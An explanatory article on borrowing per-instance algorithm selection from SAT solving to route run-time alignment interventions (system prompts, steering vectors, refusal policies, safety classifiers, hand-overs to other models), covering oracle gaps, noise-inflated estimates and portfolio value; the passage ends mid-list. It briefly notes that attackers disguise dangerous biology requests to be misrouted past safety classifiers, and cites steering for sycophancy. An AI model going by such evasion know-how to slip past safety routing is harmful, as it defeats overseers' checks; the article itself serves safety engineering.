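# Choosing an alignment intervention for each input: lessons from per-instance algorithm selection

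## Selecting a solver for each problem, and an intervention for each input

Algorithm selection is the task of choosing, for each problem, the algorithm in a fixed set that should solve it best. Computer scientists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly for hard search problems, where a program that finishes quickly on one problem may never finish on another.

The operator of a language model (a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers text with text) faces a similar choice. Without retraining the model, the operator can add instructions, alter the model's internal computation, tighten the rules on what it refuses, block a message, or pass the message to another model. These run-time changes are called interventions. An intervention that improves the reply to one message can worsen the reply to another, so it may help to have a program, called a router or, in older terminology, a selector,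 that chooses an intervention for each message.

### Rice's formulation

The most studied case is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT solver determines whether a logical formula over true-or-false variables, such as "(x or y) and (x or not y)", can be made true by some assignment of values. Every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case, so solvers rely on rules of thumb about where to search first. Different rules suit different formulas.

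Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff (2018), in *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*, describe the usual contrast between two kinds of solver. Some solvers search a tree of possible assignments and are designed for structured formulas like those from industry. Others use local search, repeatedly adjusting an initial guess, and are designed for randomly generated formulas. Someone with a mix of formulas would want both kinds of solver and a way to know when to use each.

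Rice (1975) put this in general form in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, a Purdue University technical report published in print in 1976. The formulation has a set of instances, which are the problems that may arrive, and a set of algorithms, which later writers often call the portfolio. A performance measure m assigns a number to each pair of algorithm and instance. The unknown is the selection mapping S, which takes an instance and returns one algorithm. If lower values of m are better, as with running time, the goal is to find the S that minimizes the sum of m(S(i), i) over all instances i.

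For problems whose results are already known, the best S is a lookup table. Kotthoff (2012) points out in *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* that the hard part is finding a rule that still works on new problems. Rice's refined model therefore adds features, which are measurable properties of an instance, such as the number of variables and clauses in a formula. The selector bases its choice on these features. Nearly all practical selectors follow this model, including SATzilla, the best-known selector for SAT. Rice called determining good features "one of the most important, yet nebulous, aspects" of the problem.

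Tornede, Gehring and colleagues (2021) observe in *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* that running every algorithm on an instance to find the best one defeats the purpose of selection, because by then one of them has already solved the instance. Selectors therefore usually learn from past runs. A statistical model predicts from an instance's features how well each algorithm will perform, and the selector picks the algorithm with the best prediction. A router for interventions must likewise decide using pre-answer signals, meaning information available before any intervention has produced its answer.

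In *Automated Algorithm Selection*, Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018) distinguish per-instance selection from per-set selection, which picks one algorithm for a whole collection of instances and needs no features. They also distinguish it from running several algorithms in parallel and from schedules that try one after another. They would reserve the word "portfolio" for the parallel case, but it is also commonly used for a fixed set of algorithms to choose from.

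### What a router can choose among

The interventions in use fall into five broad kinds, and leaving the model alone is always a further option.

- A system prompt is a block of instructions that the operator places ahead of the conversation. Example input: a user asks whether a short story is ready to publish, and the instructions tell the model to name the weaknesses first.
- A steering vector is a direction added to the model's internal activations to push its output towards a behaviour. Example input, from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*: a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal and asks what the model thinks.
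- A stricter refusal policy widens the range of requests that the model turns down. Example input: a fourteen-year-old asks for a crash diet. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a related measure, age-appropriate behaviour rules for teenagers' accounts, on by default.
- A filter is a separate check, often a small classifier, that can stop a request or a reply. Example input: a user asks for a summary of a file, and the file contains working attack code. The classifiers in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* check everything the model reads, including files and search results, and which classifier fires affects whether the system blocks the request or switches models.
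- A hand-over sends the request to a different model. Example input: a virology question put to Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a classifier that detects such a request re-routes it to Opus 5, which has less biological capability.

A hand-over need not go to a weaker model. OpenAI planned to send conversations that show signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through the context and, in the company's tests, follows safety guidelines more consistently. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the system decides message by message and that the switch is temporary. Any builder has to decide what counts as one instance. Here it is a message, but it could be a whole conversation, or the message together with every document the model has opened.

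In Rice's formulation, the Fable 5 arrangement for biology is a selector with a portfolio of two models. In August 2026 Anthropic kept both models the same but retrained the classifier, which is the selection rule, to let more benign questions through. Biology hand-overs then fell by about 85% in Anthropic's testing.

Steering vectors take more explaining than the rest. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Panickssery and colleagues start from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same two-option question, but one ends with the answer letter that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter that shows its opposite. They run the model on both, record the activations at one layer at the position of the letter, subtract the second list from the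 first, and average the differences over a large set of pairs. Most of what the two prompts share cancels out. The remainder is the vector v, which points from the absence of the behaviour towards its presence. While the model writes its reply, they add a multiple of v to the activations h at that layer, at every token after the user's prompt:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength and, through its sign, the direction. With a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) at layer 13 of the smallest Llama 2 model, the model called the dessert plan a great idea at α = 2 and declined to recommend it at α = −2. The model's weights never change, and making a vector took under five minutes on one graphics processor.

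Other steering methods vary this recipe. According to the comparison in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), *Activation Addition* uses a single pair of prompts, while *Inference-Time Intervention* shifts individual attention heads, which are components within a layer. Some methods already choose whether to steer. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) writes conditional steering as the formula above with an extra factor that equals 1 if the input meets a condition and 0 if not. This factor is a selector with two options, to steer or not. *ALTSTEER* (2026) likewise steers only when triggered by an internal signal related to refusal, and then moves within a single reply from refusing towards offering a constructive alternative.

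The term "steering vector" covers a family of interventions, one for every layer and strength. Solver researchers call this kind of problem algorithm configuration, and Kerschke and colleagues note that continuous settings can make the set of candidates infinite. A builder has to cut the candidates down to a short list before selecting among them. The list should also include combinations of interventions, whose effects do not simply add up. On multiple-choice tests of a larger Llama 2 model, Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability that the model gave to the answer showing each behaviour. For corrigibility, here the willingness to accept changes from its developers, the probability was 0.57 with no intervention, 0.79 with a system prompt encouraging it, 0.83 with the vector and 0.93 with both. For refusal, the prompt alone reached 0.95, and adding the vector lowered it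 to 0.92.

These averages hide the differences between inputs that are the reason to use a router. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reviews evidence that steering helps on average for many behaviours but has no effect on some inputs and backfires on others. This suggests that routing could help but doesn't establish it, because every other intervention may also fail on the inputs where steering fails. The benefit of routing depends on complementarity, the degree to which the members of a portfolio succeed on different inputs.

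### Scoring a selector against two baselines

The baseline for a selector is the best fixed intervention, the portfolio member with the best average result. Solver papers call it the single best solver. The upper bound is the oracle selector, or virtual best solver, a hypothetical selector that always picks the best member for each input. *Routeability Before Routing* (Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues, 2026) applies both terms to choosing among language models. The difference in average result between the two is the oracle gap, which is the most that a selector restricted to one member per input can gain over the best fixed intervention.

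The costs in the following table are invented. They run from 0, an ideal reply, to 10, a serious failure.

| Input | System prompt asking for candour | Steering vector against sycophancy | Hand-over to a more cautious model | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for praise of a weak business plan | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Asks what a blood test result means | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Asks how to make a virus spread more easily | 9 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
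| Writes in acute distress | 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Asks for help with a bug in some code | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

The best fixed intervention is the hand-over, which averages 3.2. It is the worst choice on three of the five inputs, but it avoids the one disaster. The oracle averages 1.2, so the oracle gap is 2.0.

Now take a real selector, which makes mistakes. Suppose it steers on the business plan, hands over the blood test and the virus question, and uses the system prompt for the distressed user and the bug. Its costs are 1, 4, 1, 3 and 1, an average of 2.0. To place that figure between the two bars, Lindauer and colleagues use a ratio:

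remaining gap = (selector's cost − oracle's cost) ÷ (best fixed cost − oracle's cost)

In this example, the value is (2.0 − 1.2) ÷ (3.2 − 1.2) = 0.4, so the selector leaves open 40% of the gap between the best fixed choice and the oracle. A value of 0 means the selector matches the oracle, 1 means it matches the best fixed choice, and anything above 1 means it does worse than always using that fixed choice.

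That selector picked the best intervention on three of the five inputs. A second selector could be equally accurate, correctly using the system prompt on the blood test and the bug and steering on the business plan, but wrongly steering on the virus question and the distressed user. Its average is 3.8 and its remaining gap is 1.3, so the operator would do better to switch it off. According to Lindauer and colleagues, selection differs from ordinary classification in this way because every instance carries a weight, which is small where all the algorithms do about equally well and large where all but one do badly.

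Researchers pick the best fixed member on training instances and score it on separate test instances, whereas the toy example uses the same five inputs for both. The selector's score should include the computation of features, which the oracle's score leaves out. Some papers report the share of the gap closed, which is 1 minus the share remaining. The ratio is undefined when the oracle gap is zero, because no selector could improve on the best fixed member.

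The usual measure for solvers is PAR10, the average running time with each timed-out run counted as ten times the time limit. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, a run that finishes in 999 seconds counts as 999, while one that would need 1,001 counts as 10,000. The normalised PAR10 that Tornede and colleagues report is the remaining gap calculated from PAR10.

### How solvers and interventions correspond

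With these definitions the two fields line up item by item. The alignment is a hypothesis, and the sections that follow test it.

| Selecting a solver | Selecting an intervention |
|---|---|
| Instance: a formula | Input: a prompt or conversation |
| Solver | Intervention |
| Features: counts of variables and clauses | Features: properties of the prompt, or activations recorded before the reply |
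| Running time | Behaviour score |
| Timeout | Serious failure |
| Tenfold penalty in PAR10 | A penalty that the operator has to set |
| Single best solver | Best fixed intervention |
| Virtual best solver | Oracle selector |

Kerschke and colleagues expect large gains from selection when the algorithms are highly complementary and when features that take little computation can distinguish the instances. If the correspondence holds, the same two conditions should determine whether an intervention router is worth building. Lu and colleagues, who study routing between whole models, call the analogy with solver selection "useful but incomplete". Scores for language models are often coarse, so many models tie for best on the same prompt. The result can also depend heavily on which models are in the portfolio.

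The analogy between solvers and interventions has further limits. A clock can measure running time, but behaviour has to be scored by a judge, which may itself be a language model. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate open-ended replies from 1 to 10, and a selector trained on ratings like these will reproduce the judge's errors. Failures can also be harder to notice. A solver that times out has returned nothing, whereas a harmful reply can look like a success to the person who asked for it. Finally, some of the messages that reach a safety router are written to be misrouted. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous biology tasks as ordinary research, and training on a collection of SAT formulas does not prepare a selector for such inputs.

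## Estimating what per-input choice could gain

A builder can work out whether a selector is worth training before training one. Scoring each candidate intervention on a sample of inputs gives an estimate of the oracle gap, and the builder can then calculate how many mistakes a selector could make before they cancelled out the potential gain. But the standard estimate of the gap is too high whenever outcomes are partly random, as a language model's are.

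For solvers, the gap between the oracle and the best fixed choice can be very large. Lindauer and colleagues report that the oracle was on average 31.8 times as fast as the best fixed solver in the 2017 competition's running-time scenarios. A selector can miss most of a speedup that large and still be useful. Kerschke and colleagues report that leading selectors for combinatorial problems have closed from 25% to 96% of the gap. Between language models, the gap is sometimes only a point or two of accuracy, so a selector's mistakes can cancel the gain much more easily.

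For large gains, the differences between interventions must therefore be large enough to outweigh the losses from the selector's mistakes. This is in addition to Kerschke and colleagues' two conditions, complementarity and informative features that take little compute to obtain.

### How accurate a selector must be

Suppose the default is a system prompt and the alternative is a steering vector, both scored from 0 to 100. The vector scores 30 points higher than the default on 20% of inputs and 10 points lower on the other 80%. Steering every input would change the average by 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 10 = −2 points, so the default is the best fixed intervention. An oracle would steer only the 20% and raise the average by 0.2 × 30 = 6 points.

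Let r be the hit rate, the share of the inputs that benefit from steering on which the selector does steer. Let f be the false-switch rate, the share of the remaining inputs on which it steers by mistake. Then

gain = 0.2 × 30 × r − 0.8 × 10 × f = 6r − 8f

and routing pays only if f is below 0.75r.

| Selector | r | f | Correct choices | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never steers | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0 |
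| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | −1.0 |
| Weak | 0.6 | 0.5 | 52% | −0.4 |
| Cautious | 0.5 | 0.1 | 82% | 2.2 |
| Eager | 0.9 | 0.3 | 74% | 3.0 |

The eager selector is right less often than a rule that never steers, but it gains the most. Steering gains 30 points on an input that benefits and loses 10 on one that doesn't, so the selector breaks even when one in four of the inputs it steers benefits. Steering at random achieves one in five, so a fairly weak signal is enough in this example. If a mistaken switch lost 40 points, the gain would be 6r − 32f, and more than half of the switches would have to be right to break even.

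*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) derives a similar condition for outcomes that either meet a standard or miss it. The selector's choice matters only on inputs where some members of the portfolio meet the standard and others miss it. Let D be the share of all inputs that are of this kind, e the fraction of them on which the selector picks a member that misses, and L the oracle gap. The selector's gain over the best fixed member is L − De, which is positive only if e is below L/D. If the gap is 5 points and D is 20%, the selector must pick wrongly on fewer than a quarter of these inputs to beat the best fixed member.

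A builder can estimate L and D from stored scores without a selector. The break-even point is only as accurate as those estimates, and chance distorts both.

### How luck inflates the oracle

Language models normally pick each word with some randomness, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. Suppose two identical interventions each succeed on 70% of attempts on every input, independently of each other. A builder runs each one once per input and credits the oracle whenever at least one succeeds. Both fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the oracle appears to succeed 91% of the time, 21 points better than either intervention. The real gain from choosing between them is zero, because whichever one the selector picks has a 70% chance of success on the next reply. With five identical interventions, the oracle appears to succeed more than 99% of the time.

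Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, separates two quantities that this calculation treats as one. The first is the chance that at least one member succeeds when all of them run. The second, which Chen calls the single-commit ceiling, is the highest success probability of any one member on that input. No selector that commits to one member in advance can exceed this ceiling, which is 70% in the example. The chance that at least one member succeeds also depends on how often both interventions fail together. It would be 70% if they always succeeded and failed together, and 100% if they never failed together.

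An operator could obtain the 91% by running both interventions and having a reliable judge keep the better reply, but running one of them twice would do just as well. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) found nearly the same result with three models on 500 competition mathematics problems. Calling all three once each produced at least one correct answer about 98% of the time, and so did calling the cheaper of the two strong models three times.

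Repeating the runs shrinks the illusion, but slowly. If the builder runs the two identical interventions ten times each and credits the oracle with the higher average, the apparent oracle falls to 78%. Fifty runs bring it to about 74%. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, or winner's curse: picking the highest of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that came out too high. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, give an approximate formula for options of equal true quality:

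inflation ≈ σ × √(2 ln M ÷ k)

Here σ is the spread of scores between repeated runs, M is the number of options and k is the number of runs of each. The formula overstates the inflation for a portfolio of two, but its general pattern holds. Halving the inflation takes four times as many runs, and every added option increases it. A builder who includes one steering vector at twenty strengths as separate options will see the oracle gap grow even if all twenty have the same effect.

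Safety behaviour is random enough for this to matter. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, twenty times each, using five random seeds and four temperatures (temperature controls how random the word choice is). A judge model classed each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The class changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. Even at temperature zero, it changed for 5% to 12%, partly because the judge was inconsistent. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, saw 5.37% of scores flip in an identical re-run at temperature zero.

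The instability is concentrated on borderline requests, where a router would also seem to help most. In Larsen's closer look at one model, fewer than 80% of the replies agreed for 89% of the copyright-related requests, while at least 80% agreed for each of the 15 requests about self-harm.

### Fifty runs of every solver

Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, identified the problem in solver research, where the single-run oracle had been standard for over a decade. Many SAT solvers make random choices as they search, so their running time on one formula varies from run to run. Cameron and colleagues first consider a portfolio of copies of one solver. If the solver's running time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 700 seconds, the fastest of n runs takes 700/n seconds on average. With ten copies, the single-run oracle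 appears ten times as fast as the solver, even though the copies are identical and choosing between them gains nothing.

Cameron and colleagues then measured the effect on real solvers. To see where randomized solvers mattered, they ran every working solver from the SAT competitions of 2007 to 2014 once on a large collection of formulas. Randomized solvers accounted for only 4% of the oracle's choices on formulas from industrial applications, which left little room for bias, but for 81% on randomly generated formulas. The team took 50 of the randomly generated formulas and ran each of 21 randomized solvers 50 times on every one, with a new seed and a limit of 5,000 seconds per run.

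For the usual oracle, Cameron and colleagues drew one run per solver at random and took the fastest. For the corrected oracle, they found the solver with the best PAR10 over its 50 runs on each formula, then scored runs drawn at random from that solver alone. PAR10 was 5,961 seconds for the usual oracle, 8,367 for the corrected oracle and 21,350 for the best fixed solver. They conclude that the usual method overstated the oracle gap by about 15%.

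Selection was still clearly worth attempting on these formulas, since the best fixed solver's PAR10 was more than two and a half times the corrected oracle's. The correction matters most for judging existing selectors. Measured against the usual oracle, a perfect selector would have had a remaining gap of 0.16, and its builders would have kept looking for a fault that didn't exist.

The bias also appeared on 44 small but hard combinatorial formulas with 12 randomized solvers. In both sets, it grew with more solvers and shrank with more runs. A little of it probably remains in the corrected figure, because the same 50 runs were used both to choose the solver and to score it.

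### Tests on language and vision models

In 2026 several groups applied the same idea to language models and related models. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested a pool that should contain no specialists. They trained a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, five times on the same geometry problems, changing only the random seed. Each of the five versions answered 240 test problems 16 times. A version covered a problem if at least 10% of its answers were correct, which meant at least two of the 16. The oracle's coverage was 11.3 percentage points higher than that of the best single version.

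To see how much of that gap was luck, they shuffled the 80 outcomes for each problem and reassigned them at random to the five versions, 16 each. This preserves each problem's difficulty but removes any real difference between the versions. Over 2,000 shuffles the average gap was 0.096, so chance alone reproduced most of the observed 0.113. A second test also preserved each version's total number of correct answers, in case one version was better overall. Neither test found significant evidence of specialization at this threshold (p = 0.074 and 0.063).

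Cakiroglu and colleagues also chose the best version for each problem using eight of each version's answers and scored it on the other eight, which reduced the gap to 0.020. Their trained selectors did no better than this small gap suggests. With disagreement on 23.3% of problems, the break-even error L/D was 0.482. Three text-based selectors had errors of 0.518, 0.500 and 0.411 and changed coverage by −0.8, −0.4 and +1.7 points, respectively. The confidence intervals for all three changes included zero.

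A test like this can miss modest specialization. In simulations with a true gap of about 0.05, it detected the gap only half the time with 16 answers per version and 90% of the time with 64. When the researchers collected 64 fresh answers, the measured gap was 0.058, compared with 0.047 from re-dealing, and the difference was still not significant. Small advantages remain possible, but the figure of 0.113 was mostly noise.

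*How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) reports a more extreme case in robot control. An oracle choosing among 16 candidate actions gained 0.102 when the same run was used to choose the action and to score it. It gained 0.009 when it chose using three runs per candidate and the chosen action was scored on a fresh run.

Other gaps were more reproducible. *VidRouteBench* (Wang, 2026) studied 16 ways of generating a video from a text prompt, each combining a model with fixed settings such as resolution. On a subset of 150 prompts and four options, choosing and scoring the best option for each prompt on the same random seed gave a gap of 0.426 on Wang's quality scale. Scoring the same choices on a second seed gave a gap of 0.199, so 47% of the original gap was reproducible.

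Wang also tested for an interaction between prompt and generator. Some prompts are hard for every generator and some generators are better on every prompt, but a router can exploit only the variation in quality that is specific to particular pairings of the two. With two runs of every pairing, Wang could compare this interaction with the variation between runs that differed only in seed. The variance was 0.585 for the interaction and 0.337 for the seeds, and the interaction was far too large to be chance (p ≈ 10⁻⁶³).

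Fowler and colleagues reached the most optimistic result. Most of them work at Martian, a model-routing company, so they have an interest in that result, but they did correct for the optimizer's curse. They ran 21 language models ten times on each question of 16 benchmarks and made the correction in two ways. First, they computed the oracle from increasing numbers of runs, fitted a curve, and estimated where the curve would level out with unlimited runs. Second, they fitted a statistical model in which each question has a difficulty and a topic and each language model has an aptitude for each topic, then computed the oracle from the inferred success rates.

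The uncorrected oracle averaged 89.4% accuracy and the corrected one 88.8%, compared with 82.4% for the best model on each benchmark. After correction, perfect selection would still remove 54% of the remaining errors on average. The inflation varied by benchmark, and on one coding benchmark the correction lowered the oracle's accuracy from 53.6% to 49.1%. The paper's headline figure of 82% fewer errors is for a different setup, in which every model runs ten times and a perfect, free judge keeps a correct answer.

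Estimates of money spent were inflated by 37.5% on average, much more than estimates of accuracy. Fowler and colleagues attribute this to skewed costs, since most replies are cheap and a few are very expensive. Harm scores are likely to be skewed in the same way, with many harmless replies and a few very harmful ones, so estimates for a safety router may need a larger correction than the accuracy estimates do.

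*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) examines a different choice, namely how many sampled answers to use in a majority vote on a science problem. An oracle that picks the best number for each problem gained 14 points with one model and 17 with another. The reachable gains, estimated by cross-validation, were 10 to 12 points for the first model and 11 to 14 for the second.

| Source | What the oracle chose | Usual gap | Corrected gap | Share kept |
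|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* | Robot actions | 0.102 | 0.009 | 9% |
| Cakiroglu and colleagues | Training seeds | 0.113 | 0.020 | 18% |
| Wang | Video generators and settings | 0.426 | 0.199 | 47% |
| *When Self-Consistency Backfires* | Number of sampled answers | 14 and 17 points | 10–12 and 11–14 points | roughly 65–85% |
| Cameron and colleagues | SAT solvers | 15,389 s | 12,983 s | 84% |
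| Fowler and colleagues | Language models | 7.0 points | 6.4 points | 91% |

The corrections range from 9% to 91%. They aren't strictly comparable because their methods differ, but the range is too wide for any standard correction, so builders have to measure their own portfolio.

A single-run figure can also be misleading when the true gap is small. In Chen's study of the three models, with 30 runs per problem, the best fixed model scored 96.13% and the estimated ceiling was 97.40%. With only one run per model, the oracle score would have been anywhere from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on the run.

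### When specialization is real

Cakiroglu and colleagues then deliberately created specialists by training one version of their model for longer on geometry problems and another on a broader set of visual mathematics problems. Each version outperformed the other on its own kind of problem. At the 10% threshold, the oracle gap was 0.054, compared with 0.032 and 0.028 in the two shuffling tests. Both tests detected the difference (p < 0.001) before anyone had fitted a router to the pool.

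Routers still gained nothing at that threshold, because the geometry model was stronger overall and more likely to get two of 16 answers right on either kind of problem. Routing helped only at a higher standard. When the required success rate was 70%, sending each problem to the version trained on its kind gained 1.9 points. The best router on a pool of four such versions gained 3.8 points, but that was one clearly positive result among 36 comparisons. Whether routing helps can therefore depend on the standard for success, so an operator should set that standard before looking at the scores.

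There is good evidence that off-the-shelf language models really do complement one another. In *The Routing Plateau* (2026), nine models answered each of 5,000 questions ten times. The oracle's accuracy was 82.7% on single runs and stayed close to that when majority verdicts replaced single answers, well above the best router's 68.4%. Simulations by Fowler and colleagues suggest that the size of this gap depends partly on how varied a workload's topics are. The oracle gained little when all the simulated questions came from one topic, and its advantage grew steadily as the mix became more varied.

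A selector can't exploit a real gap if nothing visible in the input indicates which member will do best. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, measured gaps of 9.7 to 30.7 points among eight small models on four benchmarks, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. The strongest router that worked from the prompt recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of these gaps. Shihab and colleagues distinguish the oracle gap from the part that a perfect selector could obtain using a given pre-answer signal. That part can be anything from zero to the whole gap. One weak router's results don't establish its size, because a better router might extract more from the same signal.

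An easy check on the signal is to train a simple router twice, once on the real scores and once on shuffled ones. Wang's router gained 0.188 with real scores and 0.010 with shuffled ones, so the prompts carried information. In a pool of twelve commercial video models, each with a single configuration, Wang found almost no predictable specialization. Wang attributes this to the lack of a choice of settings in that pool, since a router can predict fairly well from the prompt whether a cheaper setting is good enough. That explanation is mildly encouraging for intervention routers, which also choose among different treatments of one model.

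There is less direct evidence on interventions. Researchers who study steering, such as Gadgil and colleagues, already treat the best layer as varying by input. *Amplitude-Only FFN Intervention for Tool-Structured LLM Inference* (2026) tests changes to the strength of a model's internal activations. With one Qwen3 model, an oracle choosing among these changes for each input gained 6.87 points, while the single change that did best in training lost 0.11 points on the test. The oracle chooses after seeing the scores, so its gain includes any luck in the runs as well as real specialization. With a newer model, an exploratory selector gained 4.27 of a possible 11.99 points, so choosing among activation-level interventions for each input may help too.

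Repeated runs don't expose every kind of luck. If eight models guess independently on a four-option question, at least one will be right 90% of the time. At temperature zero, a lucky guess will usually be the same on every run, so it will look like a stable strength. Rewording the question or reordering the options should expose it. A judge with a consistent preference, such as for long replies, causes a similar problem because it will favour the same intervention in every run. The obvious remedy is to check a sample of its verdicts by hand.

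### A procedure to follow before training

The following steps need only stored scores and no selector.

1. Fix the portfolio, including the default and the option of leaving the model alone, and decide what score counts as success. Sample inputs from the traffic that the router will handle. A test set with a wider mix of topics will probably overstate the gap.
2. Run every intervention repeatedly on every input, at the temperature the operator will use in deployment. Sixteen runs of five interventions on 300 inputs make 24,000 replies. Use a new random seed for each input. When Wang's router trained and tested on clips that all shared one seed, its gain appeared to be 0.224, and with independent seeds it was 0.155.
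3. Split the runs of each intervention into two halves. On the first half, find the best intervention for each input and the best fixed intervention overall. Score both on the second half. Then swap the halves and average the two results.
4. Calculate the ordinary oracle gap from all the runs as well. It tends to be too high, and the split-half figure tends to be too low, because a choice based on few runs misses some of the real winners. The true gap probably lies between them. For one of the robot models these two bounds were 33% and 66% of the single-run gain.
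5. Shuffle the outcomes among the interventions within each input a few thousand times, recalculating the gap each time. If the shuffled gaps are typically as large as the real one, the scores give no evidence of specialization.
6. Put the differences that survive into the break-even formula. If the hit rate and false-switch rate it demands look unattainable with the available features, keep the best fixed intervention.
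7. If the split-half gap is close to zero, check that the test could have found a gap worth having. Add an artificial advantage of that size to the stored scores and see how often the shuffling test detects it. If it usually misses, collect more runs and repeat. If it usually succeeds, stop and deploy the best fixed intervention.

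## Choosing the interventions to select among

The oracle gap depends on the portfolio, so changing the members also changes the most that a selector could gain. It is more useful to choose members by how much each adds to the others than to keep the few with the highest average scores. Those few may all succeed on the same inputs, in which case a selector gains nothing by choosing between them.

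### Three measures of a member's value

Suppose a builder tries three interventions on 100 inputs. Two are steering vectors for the same behaviour from neighbouring layers, and the third is a hand-over to a more cautious model. Each reply either meets the standard or misses it, with these invented results:

| Number of inputs | Vector at layer 13 | Vector at layer 14 | Hand-over |
|---|---|---|---|
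| 60 | meets | meets | misses |
| 20 | meets | meets | meets |
| 2 | meets | misses | misses |
| 1 | misses | meets | misses |
| 10 | misses | misses | meets |
| 7 | misses | misses | misses |

The standalone score is the number of inputs on which a member succeeds by itself. The marginal contribution is what the portfolio loses when the builder removes that member and keeps the rest. If v(A) is the value of a portfolio A, here the number of inputs on which at least one member succeeds, then

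marginal contribution of i = v(A) − v(A without i)

The three members together succeed on 93 inputs. Without the hand-over they succeed on 83, so the hand-over contributes 10.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it is the standard way to divide a group's earnings fairly. Imagine that the members join an empty portfolio one at a time, and credit each with the increase in value at the moment it joins. A member's Shapley value is its average credit over all n! possible joining orders:

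φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(members before i, plus i) − v(members before i)]

Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues (2016) point out in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios* that an algorithm's standalone score is what it adds to an empty portfolio, while its marginal contribution is what it adds after all the other algorithms have been included.

When every result is a success or a failure, a shortcut is to split the credit for each input equally among the members that succeed on it. This works because the first successful member to join gets all the credit, and each is equally likely to be first. The layer-13 vector therefore gets half of 60, a third of 20 and all of 2, which makes 38.7.

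| Member | Standalone score | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector at layer 13 | 82 | 2 | 38.7 |
| Vector at layer 14 | 81 | 1 | 37.7 |
| Hand-over | 30 | 10 | 16.7 |

If there is room for only two members, choosing them by standalone score gives the two vectors, which together cover 83 inputs, while choosing by marginal contribution gives the hand-over and the layer-13 vector, which cover 92. But marginal contributions also make the vectors look almost worthless, even though removing both would leave 63 more inputs uncovered. If the two vectors were identical, each would have a marginal contribution of zero, and a builder who deleted every member with a zero would lose both.

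The Shapley values avoid that mistake, since they add up to the full 93 and assign most of it to the vectors. But they are no better for choosing which interventions to include, because the top two are again the near-duplicates. Fréchette and colleagues say that the measure isn't an automatic technique for building a portfolio.

### Solver contributions in the SAT competitions

Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2012) argued for judging solvers by their marginal contributions in *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors*, using the 2011 SAT competition. They built SATzilla selectors from the ordinary solvers in each of three categories and measured how many fewer formulas a selector solved when one solver was missing. The percentages below exclude formulas that no solver in the portfolio could solve.

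In the category for industrial applications, the selector solved only 0.4% fewer formulas without Glucose2, the competition's winner. The largest loss from removing any single solver was 1.6%, for MPhaseSAT64, which had ranked 9th of 26. With about 250 solvable formulas, the two losses amount to about one and four formulas. The effect was clearer in the category for hand-crafted formulas, where the selector solved 8.1% fewer formulas without Sol, a solver that had ranked 11th of 24.

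How often a selector picks a member is also a poor guide to that member's value. EagleUP accounted for 51.3% of the randomly generated formulas that SATzilla solved, because SATzilla ran it briefly on every formula before making a selection. Its marginal contribution was only 2.2%, since other solvers of the same type could handle nearly all of those formulas. Two versions of a solver called March had running times with a correlation of 0.9974. Their marginal contributions were 0% and 0.2% individually, but 4.0% as a pair.

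Some of the smaller figures probably reflect retraining the selector rather than losing the solver. The selector for hand-crafted formulas chose Glucose2 for only 0.5% of them, yet the selector built without Glucose2 solved 3.6% fewer. Sol's result is more reliable, because removing Sol also lowered the oracle's score, by 6.4%.

Fréchette and colleagues then computed Shapley values for four competitions between 2009 and 2014, using the oracle's performance as the value of a portfolio. Many solvers that had tied at or near zero on marginal contribution now had distinct scores. In the 2014 category for hand-crafted formulas, two versions of a solver called Riss each had a marginal contribution of zero and a Shapley value of 6.9, which suggests that a portfolio should include one of them. Minipure, in the 2013 category for industrial applications, changed rank the most. It came third from last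 on its own, with 156 formulas solved against the leader's 231, but second by Shapley value, because it solved many formulas that few other solvers could.

These values assume an oracle selector. Fréchette and colleagues warn that a real selector may not be able to use every solver with a positive Shapley value.

### Hydra: building members that fill the gaps

So far the candidates have been finished solvers. A steering vector or a system prompt has settings that a builder can tune, and tuning each candidate for the best average score tends to produce several similar all-rounders. Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2010), in *Hydra*, solved the same problem for SAT with a procedure that needs only one highly adjustable solver:

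1. Search for the configuration with the best average performance. This is the first member.
2. Change the scoring rule. On each training instance, a new candidate receives its own score or the current portfolio's score, whichever is better.
3. Search for the configuration that does best under the new rule.
4. Run it on all the training instances and add it to the set.
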